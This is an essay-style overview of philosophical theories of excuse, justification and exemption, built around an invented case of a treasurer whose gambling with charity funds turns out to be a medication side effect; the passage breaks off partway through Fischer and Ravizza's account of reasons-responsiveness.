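# Excuses and the withdrawal of blame when a hidden cause of wrongdoing is discovered

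## Wrongdoing, blame and excuse: the basic distinctions

In moral philosophy, an excuse is a fact about a person's situation or state that makes it inappropriate to blame them for a wrong act, or to blame them fully, though the act remains wrong. Examples include exhaustion, threats, illness and honest ignorance. Some excuses are obvious at the time, but others are discovered only after people have begun to blame the person, as when a doctor finds a tumour or a defence lawyer learns of a deeply damaging childhood. People often soften or withdraw their blame at that point, and philosophers disagree about when they are right to do so. The same question has begun to arise for artificial intelligence systems whose harmful actions trace back to an accident of their training, but the concepts for answering it come from the human case.

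In an invented example, the treasurer of a small charity that runs a night shelter moves £60,000 from its account to online betting sites over eight months. She loses all of it, and the shelter closes. The trustees dismiss her, donors write furious letters, and her friends on the board stop speaking to her. Some weeks later, a specialist finds that she had been taking a medicine whose known side effects include compulsive gambling, as is true of a few real medicines. She had never gambled before the prescription, and the urge fades soon after she stops taking it.

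### Wrong acts and blameworthy people

We can establish that what the treasurer did was wrong without knowing her state of mind. In *What Is an Excuse?*, Erin Kelly proposes that an act is wrong if nobody could justify that type of behaviour to the people it affects, and she bases the standard on what a morally motivated person would do. No one could justify the transfers to the people who lost their beds. Kelly chooses this standard for the sake of victims. Telling someone that he suffered no wrong, because the wrongdoer was incapable of treating him better, would deny what happened to him.

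The treasurer also caused the loss, but causing a harm is different from being morally responsible for it. *Moral Responsibility*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of someone who flips a switch and sets off an explosion she had no reason to expect. She may not be to blame for it. Moral responsibility is the relation between a person and an act that makes it proper to hold her to account for it, and it requires capacities that causing a harm does not. A small child, for example, can start a fire without having the capacities needed to be morally responsible for it.

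Blame covers more than anger. Kelly includes resentment and indignation, which are among what the philosopher P. F. Strawson called the reactive attitudes. She also includes disappointment, demanding an apology, lowering one's expectations and ending a friendship, so long as these express moral criticism of the person. To be blameworthy is to be a fitting target of such responses. Many philosophers explain "fitting" by comparison with other emotions. To fear something is to see it as dangerous, and the fear is fitting if the thing is dangerous. Similarly, to resent someone is to see her as having, for instance, shown too little concern for others, and the resentment is fitting only if she did. Whether someone is blameworthy therefore depends on facts about her, not on whether anyone blames her.

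### Justification, excuse and exemption

According to van Loon's *The Grounds of Excuses* (2023), most philosophers think blameworthiness has two parts: the act was morally objectionable, and the agent was responsible for it. An accused person can contest either part.

A justification is a fact that shows the act was not wrong. *Forgiveness*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of a stranger in a crowded market who treads hard on your foot. You snap at him, then see that he was quietly alerting you to a pickpocket, so he did you no wrong. An excuse leaves the wrong in place. A parent under great emotional strain who screams at her child over a spilt drink should not have done it, and the child did not deserve it, but the strain counts in her favour. An exemption concerns the person more broadly. Unlike the exhausted parent, an exempt person is not, at least for now,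 someone of whom others can demand better conduct. A toddler who bites another toddler is exempt. His parents pull him away and teach him not to bite, but they do not resent him.

The treasurer's transfers were not justified. The trustees would have had no complaint if she had emptied the account to get the residents out of a burning building, but she spent the money on roulette. Exemption also fits her case poorly, because she went on running her household and keeping her promises to friends. If the medicine helps her case, it is mainly as an excuse, though one could argue for a narrow exemption limited to gambling and to the months of treatment.

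The boundary between excuse and justification is less settled than these examples suggest. Alvarez and Littlejohn, in *When Ignorance is No Excuse*, describe someone who fills a friend's car from a petrol can that, unknown to him, holds gin. They take it as common ground that a blameless mistake of this sort clears him of blame, but whether he did wrong at all is debated. Baron, in *Justifications and excuses*, takes up the general question of whether a person who acts on a reasonable but mistaken belief has a justification or only an excuse. *Excuse, justification and collapse* addresses the broader worry that one could recast every excuse as a justification that made the conduct permissible.

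Two cases in Paulina Sliwa's *The Power of Excuses* (2019) count against such a complete merger. In one, a villain with a gun threatens to kill a woman's child unless she compliments his hideous sweater. She lies, and she is right to do so. In the other, the police intimidate a witness into giving false testimony, and a court convicts an innocent person. The threats were serious, but less serious than years in prison, so the witness should have refused, though the intimidation may still excuse her. The treasurer resembles the witness, because no craving, however strong, makes it permissible to gamble with the shelter's money.

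### Control and knowledge

Most theorists say that an agent is responsible for an act only if she had enough control over it and knew enough about it. *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, illustrates the knowledge condition with John, who presses a wall button at a fitness centre. The button starts a treadmill Mary is standing on, and she falls and breaks her arm. John's blameworthiness seems to depend on whether he knew what the button did, whether he knew that pressing it was wrong (or at least that it would hurt someone), whether he foresaw an injury, and, more controversially, whether he believed he could have done something else. If he took the button for a light switch, he fails almost all of these tests.

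The treasurer knew whose money it was, knew that she had no right to it, and could see the balance falling. She did not know that a drug was producing the urge, but that ignorance alone would not excuse theft, since few people know where their desires come from. Her excuse has to rest on control. The drug gave her a motive that she could not resist, or could resist only with unusual difficulty. Theories of control differ over how much difficulty is enough to excuse someone.

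An excuse can fail because of something the agent did earlier. Suppose John had thrown away the operating booklet unread, or walked past a sign reading "Caution: activates treadmill". He would still not have known what the button did, but his ignorance would have been his own fault, and most philosophers deny that culpable ignorance fully excuses. Holly Smith calls the earlier lapse a "benighting act", an act or omission that causes a person's own later ignorance. Any blame John bears for Mary's arm is then derivative, meaning that it rests on his blameworthiness for the earlier lapse.

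This idea leads to a regress. If John is to blame for throwing away the booklet, it seems that he must have known at the time that he ought to read it. If he did not know that either, we must look for a still earlier lapse. Michael Zimmerman and Gideon Rosen conclude that the chain can end only where the person did something she consciously believed to be wrong, all things considered. Such cases may be rare, and if so, many people who do wrong in ignorance have an excuse. Most philosophers find that conclusion unacceptable, but they disagree about which step to reject. Some reply that a person can be to blame for an act she believes is wrong even if she is not thinking about its wrongness at the time. William FitzPatrick argues that ignorance is culpable if it comes from laziness, arrogance or incuriosity and the person could reasonably have been expected to do better. Neil Levy objects that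 someone who does not see her vices as vices has, by her own lights, no reason to correct them. His objection has some force against blaming people for a whole moral outlook, but less against blaming them for ignoring a warning sign, because reading a sign takes no special insight into one's own character.

Earlier fault can defeat an excuse based on lack of control in the same way. People tend to feel less sympathy for a man who has gambled away his wages than for someone whose troubles are not of his own making, and they are often ambivalent about addicts. Kelly explains this by asking whether the agent ought to have avoided the present obstacles, and could have done so without undue burden.

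Whether the treasurer is excused depends on details that the story so far leaves open. If her doctor never mentioned gambling and she had no other warning, her excuse stands. It is much weaker if the doctor told her to report any new urge to bet, and she noticed one in the first month but kept quiet because she was enjoying herself. It might have been too much to ask her to give up a medicine she needed, but it was reasonable to expect her to telephone the doctor. This is so even if by the sixth month she could hardly stop. The case is harder to judge if her only warning was in a leaflet she didn't read. She was careless, but many patients are careless about leaflets, and it is hard to believe that such a small lapse makes her fully to blame for the shelter's closure.

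### What a discovery changes

The specialist's finding changes the evidence about the treasurer, but the shelter is still closed and the act was still wrong. The trustees had reasoned that someone who bets with a shelter's money must care very little about the people who sleep there. This inference from act to person is usually sound, and Rosen, whom van Loon quotes, defines an excuse as any consideration that blocks it. The trustees' blame was reasonable given what they knew, but it was mistaken, much as a careful jury can convict an innocent man.

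For this reason the trustees should correct their blame rather than merely stop blaming her. If they had grown tired of being angry, the accusation would still stand, and she would have no claim to have it withdrawn. Once they accept the excuse, they have reason to tell the donors that they misjudged her. They would have reason to blame her again if an old bank statement showed that she had been betting with the charity's money a year before the prescription.

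A discovered cause is not necessarily an excuse. An ordinary embezzler's greed also has causes, such as his temperament, his upbringing and the company he kept, but a full account of them might leave him just as blameworthy. The medicine matters because it bears on how much control the treasurer had.

Forgiveness also ends blame, but someone who forgives still judges that the act was wrong and that the wrongdoer had no good excuse. Most philosophers therefore hold that one cannot wholly excuse and wholly forgive the same act, though a few disagree. Lucy Allais argues in *Freedom and Forgiveness* that a forgiver gives up resentment she is still entitled to, without any new evidence that would make it inappropriate, and so gives the wrongdoer more than she is due. Others think forgiveness must respond to a change in the wrongdoer, such as an apology or repentance. On either view, a donor who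 learned that the treasurer could not have stopped herself, and then told her "I forgive you", would be treating her as guilty. According to Phillips-Garrett, to excuse someone is to recognise that she does not deserve the blame, whereas a person may forgive out of compassion a wrongdoer who fully deserves it.

*Forgiveness and Mercy* (Allais, 2008) describes mercy as leniency about punishment that is due. A judge who finds the treasurer fully to blame may still show mercy by shortening her sentence because she has small children. Mercy is possible only while some punishment remains, but a victim can forgive a wrongdoer who has already served the whole term.

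### Partial excuses, and what is left

Many excuses reduce blame without removing it. Kelly compares a thief who is desperate for money to treat a sick child with one who wants video games, and an irritable remark made in pain with one made out of jealousy. The desperate thief and the person in pain still do wrong, but each is less to blame. Criminal courts can consider such differences at sentencing, after they have decided guilt. If the treasurer's urge was strong but she resisted it whenever a colleague was in the room, she may have only a partial excuse. A victim may then partly excuse her and forgive only what the excuse does not cover.

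Even if the treasurer is fully excused, the shelter's residents were wronged and are still without beds. Kelly uses tort law, which compensates people for wrongful harm, as a model for separating that loss from blame. Someone who damages property while heroically saving a life may have to pay the owner. The treasurer may likewise owe the charity what she can repay, perhaps alongside a doctor who failed to warn her. Sliwa adds that an excused wrongdoer still has something to apologise for and feel distress about, and infers that an excuse changes how a person is responsible without cancelling her responsibility. Philosophers who think an excuse does cancel responsibility must explain the apology another way. They might appeal to agent-regret, the particular regret people feel at having brought about a harm themselves. But Kelly reserves that term for acts that were not wrong, and the treasurer's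 act was wrong. Whoever is to blame, if anyone, the doctor should change the prescription and the trustees should require a second signature on transfers to help prevent a repeat.

Some disagreements about excuse rest on two senses of responsibility, which the philosopher Gary Watson distinguished. An act is attributable to a person if it issues from her values and so reveals what she stands for. She is accountable for it if others may fairly hold her to the demand she broke and respond adversely to the breach. A person can be responsible in one sense but not the other. For example, a man whose brutal childhood left him with cruel values may do things that are fully attributable to him, but it seems unfair to hold him to account in the ordinary way because his upbringing made it so hard for him to learn respect for others. By contrast, if the treasurer hated what she was doing and went on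 caring about the shelter, the gambling was barely attributable to her.

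## Theories on which an excuse shows there was no ill will

Different excuses deny different things. "I thought it was sugar" denies knowledge, "I tripped" denies control over one's body, and "I snapped" denies control over one's temper. In *A Plea for Excuses* (1956), the Oxford philosopher J. L. Austin distinguishes giving in to temptation from losing control of oneself. In his example, the ice cream at a college dinner is cut into one segment per person, and Austin, tempted, takes two. He doesn't snatch the food or wolf it down, so he has given in without losing control. He observes that people often give in calmly and "even with finesse". *The Power of Excuses* uses the passage to show that being tempted is not the same excuse as losing control, if it is an excuse at all. The treasurer's case raises the same doubt, since she would probably have looked calm to anyone watching her type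 as she moved the shelter's money.

According to one influential family of theories, all excuses show that a wrong act did not express the ill will or indifference it seemed to express.

### Resentment and the will behind an act

The idea comes from Strawson's lecture *Freedom and Resentment* (1962), which begins with how much we mind what others feel towards us. If someone treads on your hand by accident while trying to help you, it may hurt as much as if he had done it out of contempt, but you won't resent it in the same way. Similarly, you are grateful to someone who meant to help you, but not to someone whose plans happened to benefit you. Resentment and gratitude respond to the quality of a person's will, meaning the regard or disregard for others that an act expresses.

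Pamela Hieronymi's book on the lecture, *Freedom, Resentment, and the Metaphysics of Morals* (2020), puts this as a formula in which a reactive attitude is x's reaction to what x perceives or believes about the quality of y's will towards z. A resident who resents the treasurer is both x and z, a donor who is indignant on the residents' behalf is only x, and the treasurer, if she feels guilty, is both x and y. Heyndels, in *Excuses, Exemptions, and the Challenges to Social Naturalism*, suggests that the formula mentions belief because people can be wrong about someone's will. If the donors saw contempt in the transfers and there was none, their indignation is based on a mistake.

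Strawson divides the considerations that soften resentment into two groups. The first includes "He didn't know", "He didn't mean to", "He was pushed" and "They left him no alternative". Someone who accepts one of these pleas still treats the agent as a responsible person and still demands goodwill from him. She concludes only that this injury was consistent with his having shown goodwill. The group also includes "It was the only way", which may be a justification rather than an excuse. None of these pleas applies to the treasurer, because she knew whose money it was and nobody forced her to take it.

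Pleas of the second kind change how people see the agent. Some refer to abnormal circumstances, such as severe recent strain or a suggestion made under hypnosis, and people may then say "He wasn't himself". Strawson takes this odd phrase seriously. If the man wasn't himself when he acted, we resent him less for what he did, or not at all. Other pleas refer to an abnormal or undeveloped agent, such as a child, a person with severe schizophrenia, or someone whose behaviour is "purely compulsive". These tend to move people towards the objective attitude, in which they see the agent as a thing to manage, treat, train or avoid. They may still pity him, fear him or love him in some ways, but they can't resent or forgive him. They can still fight or negotiate with him, but they can't quarrel or reason with him.

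"She wasn't herself" suits the treasurer well, since the urge came and went with the medicine.

### Where compulsion belongs

Compulsion is hard to place in this scheme. Strawson puts "He couldn't help it" in the first group when someone pushed him or left him no choice, but he puts purely compulsive behaviour in the second. The difference seems to be whether the obstacle lies outside the agent's mind. A craving would then belong in the second group, and the treasurer's friends would have reason to take the objective attitude towards her.

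That goes too far. Suppose that during the eight months she quarrelled with a neighbour about a fence and later apologised, and the neighbour forgave her. Nobody who heard about the medicine would conclude that the quarrel had been a pretence. Strawson admits that his contrast is crude and that the two attitudes can overlap. Parents treat a small child partly as someone to train and partly as someone to reason with, and a psychoanalyst suspends ordinary reactions to a patient in the hope of making the suspension unnecessary. The treasurer's friends could likewise take an objective view of her gambling and an ordinary view of everything else she did. But Strawson does not explain what would justify them in treating the gambling differently.

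Later philosophers classify such cases differently. Heyndels reports that, for Hieronymi, an excuse shows that we were mistaken about someone's will, whereas with an exemption the ill will "does not matter in the usual way". If the treasurer is exempt in this sense, the donors may have been right that she disregarded the residents. Sliwa, in *The Power of Excuses*, counts the capacity for self-control among the basic faculties of a moral agent. Someone who lacks it, even temporarily, is exempt, but someone who has it and loses control under pressure has an excuse. Kelly treats a compulsive liar as a candidate for an excuse, because he lies intentionally and for reasons others can criticise.

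If the treasurer's compulsion exempts her, she may not have wronged the shelter's residents. Sliwa holds that exempt people have no obligations to break, so someone who reveals your secret during a psychotic episode harms you without wronging you. Kelly thinks moral obligations bind anyone who can respond to reasons of any kind, including selfish ones. The treasurer could still respond to reasons, so by Kelly's test she wronged the residents. This seems right, and it counts against treating her compulsion as an exemption in Sliwa's sense.

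### Why determinism would not excuse everyone

Determinism is the thesis that the past and the laws of nature fix everything that happens, including every choice. Strawson argues that its truth would not make his pleas apply to everyone, though it may seem that if a drug can excuse the treasurer by causing her to gamble, other kinds of causes should excuse everyone else. The first group of pleas could apply to every injury only if people never showed ill will, and determinism does not imply this "reign of universal goodwill". The second group applies to people who are abnormal, and no consistent thesis can imply that everyone is abnormal.

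We can also take the objective attitude towards normal people, and we sometimes do so for relief from the strains of a relationship or out of curiosity. Strawson doubts that human beings could keep it up. He adds that if we did have a choice, it would be rational to decide by weighing what human life would gain and lose, and the truth of determinism would not affect that.

Strawson observes that when people stop resenting a man with delusions, their reason is not that his behaviour had causes of the sort that all behaviour may have. Children gradually become people whom others can hold responsible, and Strawson says it would be grotesque to describe this as a gradual escape from determinism. By the same reasoning, the specialist's finding cannot excuse the treasurer merely by showing that something caused the transfers.

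The step about abnormality is weaker. Paul Russell replied in 1992 that people exempt the man with delusions because of what he cannot do, not because he is unusual. Unlike abnormality, incapacity could be universal, as it would be if a disease blinded everyone. Strawson himself writes that we take the objective attitude towards abnormal people because we see them as "incapacitated" for ordinary relationships, which supports Russell. *Taking the Straight Path. P.F. Strawson's Later Work on Freedom and Responsibility* (De Mesel, 2022) summarises a related objection from Russell. Even if nobody needs to justify being prone to resentment in general, particular instances of resentment can still be inappropriate, and Strawson has not ruled out that determinism would make every instance inappropriate.

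Hieronymi's reconstruction suggests an answer. She imagines a society where everyone naturally has only the inhibitions, attention and memory that we have when fairly drunk. Its members would not all be exempt, because they would expect less of one another, and less would count as ill will. Similarly, if incapacity always means falling short of what people ordinarily manage, not everyone can be incapacitated. In a society where everyone had the treasurer's cravings, a sensible charity would not give one person control of its account, and people would probably think less badly of someone who stole from it.

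This view seems to turn whatever is ordinary into the moral standard, though ordinary conduct has often been terrible. As Heyndels explains, Hieronymi replies that a society's demands are always under pressure from two sides. They tend to adjust to how people usually behave, but critics can defend ideals that almost everyone violates, at the risk that others will treat them as problems or curiosities. This reply leaves room for moral criticism, but it is less clear that it answers Russell. Even in the drunken society some people would break the lower standards, and a determinist can still ask whether any of those people could have met them.

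Heyndels also doubts that Hieronymi has dealt with what she calls the "crucial objection", that people may be unable to give up a practice and yet have no justification for it. Strawson would say that justification makes sense only within the practice. For example, we can justify a particular inference from past experience, but it makes no sense to ask what justifies learning from experience as a whole. Heyndels accepts this as a reading of Strawson but thinks it would take many more examples to persuade an opponent.

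Strawson eventually gave up one of his arguments. In 1995 the philosopher Rajendra Prasad pointed out that determinism might make blame inappropriate by itself, without making any of the listed pleas true. To rule this out, Strawson would have to assume that only those pleas can make blame inappropriate, which is the point in dispute. De Mesel shows that Strawson accepted the criticism and instead set out conditions for acting freely, all of which he thought compatible with determinism. For example, the agent must know what he is doing and must not be under "overwhelming external or internal compulsion". Elsewhere Strawson says he thinks that if a man failed to help someone, the plea that it wasn't in his nature to help would reinforce our criticism.

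### Excuses and broken obligations

In *Responsibility and the Moral Sentiments* (1994), R. Jay Wallace builds a theory of excuses on Strawson's first group. He holds that our obligations govern our choices, and govern our bodily movements only through those choices. Suppose a man breaks his neighbour's window. If someone pushed him into it, he made no relevant choice. If he broke it by accident while playing cricket, he chose to hit the ball but not to break the window. If a gunman ordered him to smash it, he chose to smash it rather than be shot, and morality permits that choice. In each case the excuse shows that he did not violate an obligation. The theory explains why it would be irrational to accept someone's excuse and go on blaming him.

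However, Wallace's view also implies that people with excuses have done nothing wrong. The intimidated witness is a counterexample, since she chose wrongly and may still have an excuse. Sliwa adds in *The Power of Excuses* that tiredness doesn't change what a parent owes her child or whether she shouts intentionally, so Wallace can't explain how tiredness excuses her. Sliwa also doubts that obligations are about choices. A father who promises to collect his child from nursery is obliged to collect her, and the child's mother would be right to worry if he promised only to choose to do so.

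Wallace's category also includes cases that don't need an excuse. If someone drugs you unconscious, wraps your fingers round a gun and pulls the trigger, you have not killed anyone. Heyndels raises a similar objection against Hieronymi, who would count the discovery that an apparent person is a puppet as an excuse. She says that our demands stay in place when we excuse someone, but nobody makes moral demands of a puppet.

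The treasurer chose to gamble with the shelter's money rather than endure the craving, and morality forbids that choice, so Wallace cannot excuse her and could only exempt her. He exempts people who lack the general power to understand moral reasons and govern their behaviour by them, but she had that power. He does allow selective exemptions, which cover only part of what a person does. Kelly finds these hard to reconcile with his view that what matters is having the general power. She also worries that if we ask whether someone could have responded to a particular moral reason on a particular occasion, any wrongdoer might claim the excuse, because we cannot reliably tell an incapacity from a capacity that someone failed to use.

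### Good intentions that fail

*The Power of Excuses* proposes that excuses such as tiredness, ignorance and threats work by showing that a wrong act did not result from the lack of a morally adequate intention. Sliwa means a "present-directed" intention, a plan that guides what someone is doing now. Such an intention is different from a desire. While you are out running, you can still want to work, but you can't be guided by an intention to stay at your desk. Similarly, a student who cheats in an exam may still have wanted to be honest. We can normally infer that she had no intention of being honest, but an excuse blocks that inference.

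Ignorance can excuse someone by showing that they had no ill will. If Jones stirs poison into Smith's tea with every reason to think it is sugar, he has an excuse, because he intends only to sweeten the tea. But if he took the packet from the bathroom cupboard without reading the label, his excuse fails, because he lacked the intention to check. Mistakes about morality are harder to judge. An exhausted emergency doctor may choose the wrong treatment because she gives slightly too much weight to survival and too little to quality of life. She has some excuse, because her plan was still a reasonable way of doing what is best for the patient. A committed Nazi who reports a Jewish family may also want to do the right thing, but her idea of how to do it is monstrous, and she has no excuse.

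People can also fail to act on a good intention because they lose self-control. A woman who meant to stay calm is provoked by a colleague's remarks and pours coffee into his lap. She wanted to hurt him at that moment, so the lack of a bad motive cannot excuse her. Her usual gentleness is not enough to excuse her either. A generally discreet person who betrays your secret has still betrayed it, and her record at most gives you reason to expect that some excuse will emerge. The treasurer's lack of a gambling history is evidence of this kind.

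Sliwa, following Richard Holton, distinguishes losing self-control from weakness of will. Someone who loses control keeps her good intention but cannot act on it, whereas a weak-willed person gives up the intention and forms a worse one, as Austin did with the ice cream, and has no excuse. Holton and Stephen Shute suggest telling the two apart by whether the person still took care of her own interests. For example, an attacker who puts on gloves before picking up the hammer has probably not lost control.

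The treasurer would have trouble passing this test. If she recorded the transfers as heating bills, or waited until the other trustees had gone home, she was still protecting herself. Even without concealment, she had to log in, move money and place bets, night after night. She could hardly have done all this without intending to gamble, and Sliwa holds that nobody can act on one of two conflicting present-directed intentions without giving up or revising the other. Sliwa also describes the loss of self-control as instantaneous, like the bursting of a balloon, though the pressure may build slowly. This description fits a parent who screams at her child much better than it fits eight months of betting.

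*The Power of Excuses* therefore seems either to leave the treasurer with no excuse or to exempt her only by denying that she wronged the residents. Neither verdict is attractive. Addicts can plan carefully to satisfy a craving, so planning alone does not show that a craving was easy to resist. The paper's view works better for precautions. Someone who knows that missing one cup of coffee will make her snap at people ought to keep a jar in the cupboard. Similarly, once the treasurer knew what happened when she was alone with the account, she had a reason to hand over the password at a calmer moment.

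### When compassion should temper blame

Kelly rejects the assumption that an excuse must deny ill will. Her examples include a prisoner who brutalises another so as not to look weak, a mistreated child who bullies a classmate, and an alcoholic who drives after drinking. They all act intentionally and show disregard for others, yet we may feel that they are not fully to blame. In her view, they have an excuse if acting well was so hard for them that it would be unreasonable to expect it. Moral rules are much harder for some people to follow than for others, and this can be unfair. Compassion is an appropriate response to someone in this position, and it should temper our blame. Victims have no duty to feel compassion, but people who see that a wrongdoer is worthy of it can also see that full blame would be misdirected.

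An advantage of this approach is that the trustees need not decide whether the treasurer was literally unable to stop. Kelly asks them to judge the treasurer by a standard they could confidently meet themselves. They would need to know how strong and constant the urge was, and it would help to know how other patients with the same side effect had behaved. If most of them had gambled without taking other people's money, her excuse would be weaker. If ordinarily decent people had repeatedly done what she did, it would be much stronger, even if a few had resisted.

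It is less clear that compassion itself excuses. One can feel compassion for a murderer who is dying in prison without thinking him any less to blame for the murder. Kelly could reply that she means compassion for someone who faced unusual obstacles to acting well. But then the obstacles provide the excuse, and compassion is our response to them. That makes her account much like theories on which excuses show a lack of control, except that she deliberately avoids saying how much control the person had.

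Kelly's caution limits the kind of blame she can justify. Someone with no excuse may still, for all we know, have been incapable of acting better. She therefore concludes that the absence of an excuse is enough to justify disappointment or a loss of trust, but not retributive blame, which treats the wrongdoer as deserving to suffer. Many people want blame to include more than she allows.

### Acting wrongly with full knowledge

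A person acting under compulsion may know exactly what she is doing. *Accountability (II)* (Bennett, 2008) describes a murderer with a brain tumour that would make almost anyone violent. Once surgeons remove it, he will be mild and law-abiding. Bennett takes it that no civilised person would blame him, but finds the reason hard to state. A locked door is an obstacle because it stops someone from doing what he wants, but this man killed willingly, so the tumour did not oppose his will. That makes it puzzling why we should call the tumour an obstacle, and why it should excuse him.

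The philosopher Moritz Schlick thought that the point of blame is to influence behaviour, so it is pointless to blame people whom no threat would have deterred. This theory does not mention ill will. Bennett agrees that it excuses roughly the right people, but he objects that someone who is indignant at cruelty is not usually trying to change the offender's behaviour. He prefers Strawson's explanation. As he reads it, resentment is out of place towards people who are unfit for ordinary adult relationships, and also where an act does not show the attitude it seems to show.

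The treasurer does not clearly fit either part. She was fit for ordinary relationships, and she took the money knowing that the residents needed it, so ignorance cannot show that she lacked ill will. Suppose she had spent her own savings first, asked several betting sites to bar her, and wept after each session. She would then seem to have cared about the residents throughout. An ordinary embezzler may also weep, so her distress cannot be her whole excuse. But a normal degree of concern for the residents would have stopped him and not her, so her transfers are not good evidence that she cared too little.

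This reply is good, but it doesn't cover every case. Suppose the medicine had also blunted her feelings, so that for eight months she gambled cheerfully and regarded the residents with contempt. Her contempt would have been real while it lasted. Her friends could still say that she wasn't herself, because they knew what she was like before and after. Nobody can say that about a man whose brutal childhood left him with cruel values, because he has never been a kinder adult. Gary Watson's discussion of the murderer Robert Harris centers on this difficulty. Strawson says that we tend to take an objective view of people who were "peculiarly unfortunate" in their upbringing, but the reason cannot be that they show no ill will.

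The reply also assumes that normal concern could not have stopped the treasurer, which is a claim about control. De Mesel argues that, for Strawson, behaviour can show good or ill will only if the agent already meets the conditions of responsibility, such as knowledge and freedom from overwhelming compulsion. The treasurer's transfers would then fail to show ill will because she lacked control over them. To decide whether she did lack control, we need to know what makes a desire irresistible, or when someone is too unresponsive to reasons to be held responsible, and the idea of ill will does not settle either question.

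## Theories on which an excuse shows a lack of control

In *Legal Responsibility and the Excuses* (1958), the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart asked why criminal courts accept excuses at all. He compared excuses with the conditions that invalidate a will or a contract. A will has no effect if the person signed it at gunpoint or took it for a receipt, because wills exist to let people choose what happens to their property. Similarly, if courts accept excuses, people can choose whether to run the risk of punishment. They can stay out of prison by obeying the law and plan their lives on that basis. Someone who goes to prison for an accident has lost this protection. This rationale does not depend on whether the defendant showed ill will. In later work Hart argued that it is fair to punish someone only if, when she acted, she had the normal capacities for obeying the law and a fair opportunity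 to use them.

A sleepwalker lacks the capacity, while a bank clerk facing an armed robber has it but lacks a fair opportunity. The treasurer might appeal to both. The craving may have impaired her capacity to leave the account alone, and a doctor who never mentioned gambling denied her an opportunity to take precautions. Hart was writing about punishment, but the same thought applies to blame, since it seems unfair to resent someone for failing to do what she could not do.

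### Why a cause is not an excuse

Michael Moore, a philosopher of criminal law, argued in *Causation and the Excuses* (1985) that an act is not excused merely because it was caused. He was rejecting what he called the causal theory of excuse, on which a hidden cause always excuses. A defence lawyer may draw on Hart's idea to support that theory, arguing that a tumour or a gene caused the crime, that the defendant never chose to have it, and that he therefore had no real chance to obey the law. Stephen Morse makes the same case as Moore for an audience of psychiatrists in *Causation, Compulsion, and Involuntariness* (1994). If everything people do has causes, and causes excuse, then everyone has an excuse for everything. But we excuse only some people, so something other than causation must distinguish them. In Morse's example, a writer turns on her desk lamp because it is getting dark and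 later eats because she is hungry. Both acts have obvious causes, but neither is compulsive.

Morse's *Avoiding Irrational NeuroLaw Exuberance* (2011) argues that even an abnormal cause does not excuse an act by itself. Morse imagines a paranoid man who constantly scans his surroundings for danger, spots a real attacker whom nobody else would have noticed, and defends himself with reasonable force. His paranoia caused the act, but he needs no excuse, because the attack was real. If he had attacked a harmless stranger under a delusion, his irrationality might excuse him. Being able to predict a crime does not excuse it either. Morse cites research in which people with both a particular enzyme deficiency and a history of childhood abuse were nine times as likely to behave antisocially. He asks what these people are unable to do. If they are unusually impulsive, that might count in their favour,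 but the statistic alone does not.

A newly discovered cause therefore matters as evidence of an incapacity. Suppose the treasurer's medicine had merely kept her awake, so that she was online at three in the morning, saw an advertisement for roulette and decided to try it with the shelter's money. She would never have stolen without the medicine, but nobody would think it excused her. The real medicine is relevant because it produces cravings, and the trustees still have to find out how far those cravings impaired her control.

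In *Brain and Blame* (1996), Morse applies this reasoning to a man he calls Spyder Cystkopf, who had a cyst in the membranes around his brain and killed his wife during a heated argument. *Impulsive Homicide Associated With an Arachnoid Cyst and Unilateral Frontotemporal Cerebral Dysfunction* (1996), a clinical report in the same issue of the journal, describes a very similar man. He was 65, had no history of violence, and abruptly strangled his wife after she scratched his face. He seemed emotionally blunted and had little insight into why he had done it. A scan showed a large cyst pressing on parts of the left side of his brain.

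Morse argues that even a pathological cause is not in itself an excuse, and that the genuine basis of excuse is an incapacity for rationality. A man who killed his wife only because he had slept badly would have no excuse. It is natural to blame the cyst if Cystkopf would not have killed his wife without it, but on Morse's view his excuse depends on whether he could see, during the quarrel, that he had no good reason to kill her, and whether he could act on that thought.

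The scan cannot settle this question. Morse says that "actions speak louder than images", and that someone who behaves rationally in many different circumstances is rational even if his brain looks abnormal. Similarly, he says, a person who claims to be disabled by back pain but regularly exercises on a trampoline is not disabled, however bad her spine looks. By this standard, having had the cyst for years and kept his temper in other quarrels would weaken Cystkopf's excuse.

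This seems broadly right, but a good record is weaker evidence than the comparison suggests. Just as a bridge that carries cars every day can collapse under the first heavy lorry, a man who reasons well about his pension and his neighbours may be unable to reason at all when enraged. If Cystkopf was as blunted and as puzzled by his own act as the man in the clinical report, that would be some evidence that he had this incapacity, though many people who kill in anger are puzzled afterwards.

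Sceptics about responsibility agree that courts do not treat causation as an excuse, but they think nobody deserves to suffer for anything he did, because every act results from earlier events that the agent did not choose. This is as true of a rational person as of a deluded one. Joshua Greene and Jonathan Cohen argued in 2004 that lawyers ask whether a defendant was rational, while most people want to know whether it was really him or only his brain. They expected neuroscience to persuade people that there is no such contrast, and they would keep punishment only for its good effects. Humbach (2019), in *Do Criminal Minds Cause Crime?*, attacks the assumption that criminals' mental states cause their acts, which he thinks conflicts with physicalism, the view that everything is physical. However, many physicalists believe that a decision is itself a brain state, or depends on one, and so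 can cause an act as other physical states do.

Morse replies to the general sceptical argument that a world without responsibility "is not the legal and moral world we inhabit". This is true, but sceptics already know it and want to change our practices. Moore and Morse have shown that finding that a brain cyst or a drug caused someone's wrongdoing is no reason to excuse that person while blaming everyone else. To show that anyone deserves blame, they would still have to explain why certain capacities are enough for responsibility even though those capacities and their exercise have causes.

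### Responding to reasons

John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza offer such an explanation in *Responsibility and Control* (1998). In their view, someone controls an act if the process that produced it responds to reasons. Determinism does not rule out this kind of control. A thermostat responds to temperature even if physical laws fix everything it does, and the same may be true of a person's response to reasons, although human behavior is far more complicated.

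Control involves receptivity, the ability to recognise reasons, and reactivity, the ability to choose and act on those reasons. Burdman (2021), in *A Pluralistic Account of Degrees of Control in Addiction*, points out that many smokers are receptive but not very reactive. They agree that smoking will shorten their lives and that they ought to stop, but they keep smoking. A drinker who denies that drink is harming him may instead have a problem with receptivity.

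Fischer and Ravizza distinguish three strengths of responsiveness. A process is strongly responsive if it would lead the agent to act differently in the most similar possible situation where she had sufficient reason to do so. This is too much to require for responsibility, because it would make ordinary weakness of will an excuse. Anyone who knowingly does wrong already has sufficient reason to act differently and fails to. A process is weakly responsive if it would lead her to act differently for a sufficient reason in at least one possible situation, however remote. This is too little to require, because someone who would leave a stranger's wallet alone only if it contained a green bus ticket would meet the condition, yet can hardly be said to understand reasons.

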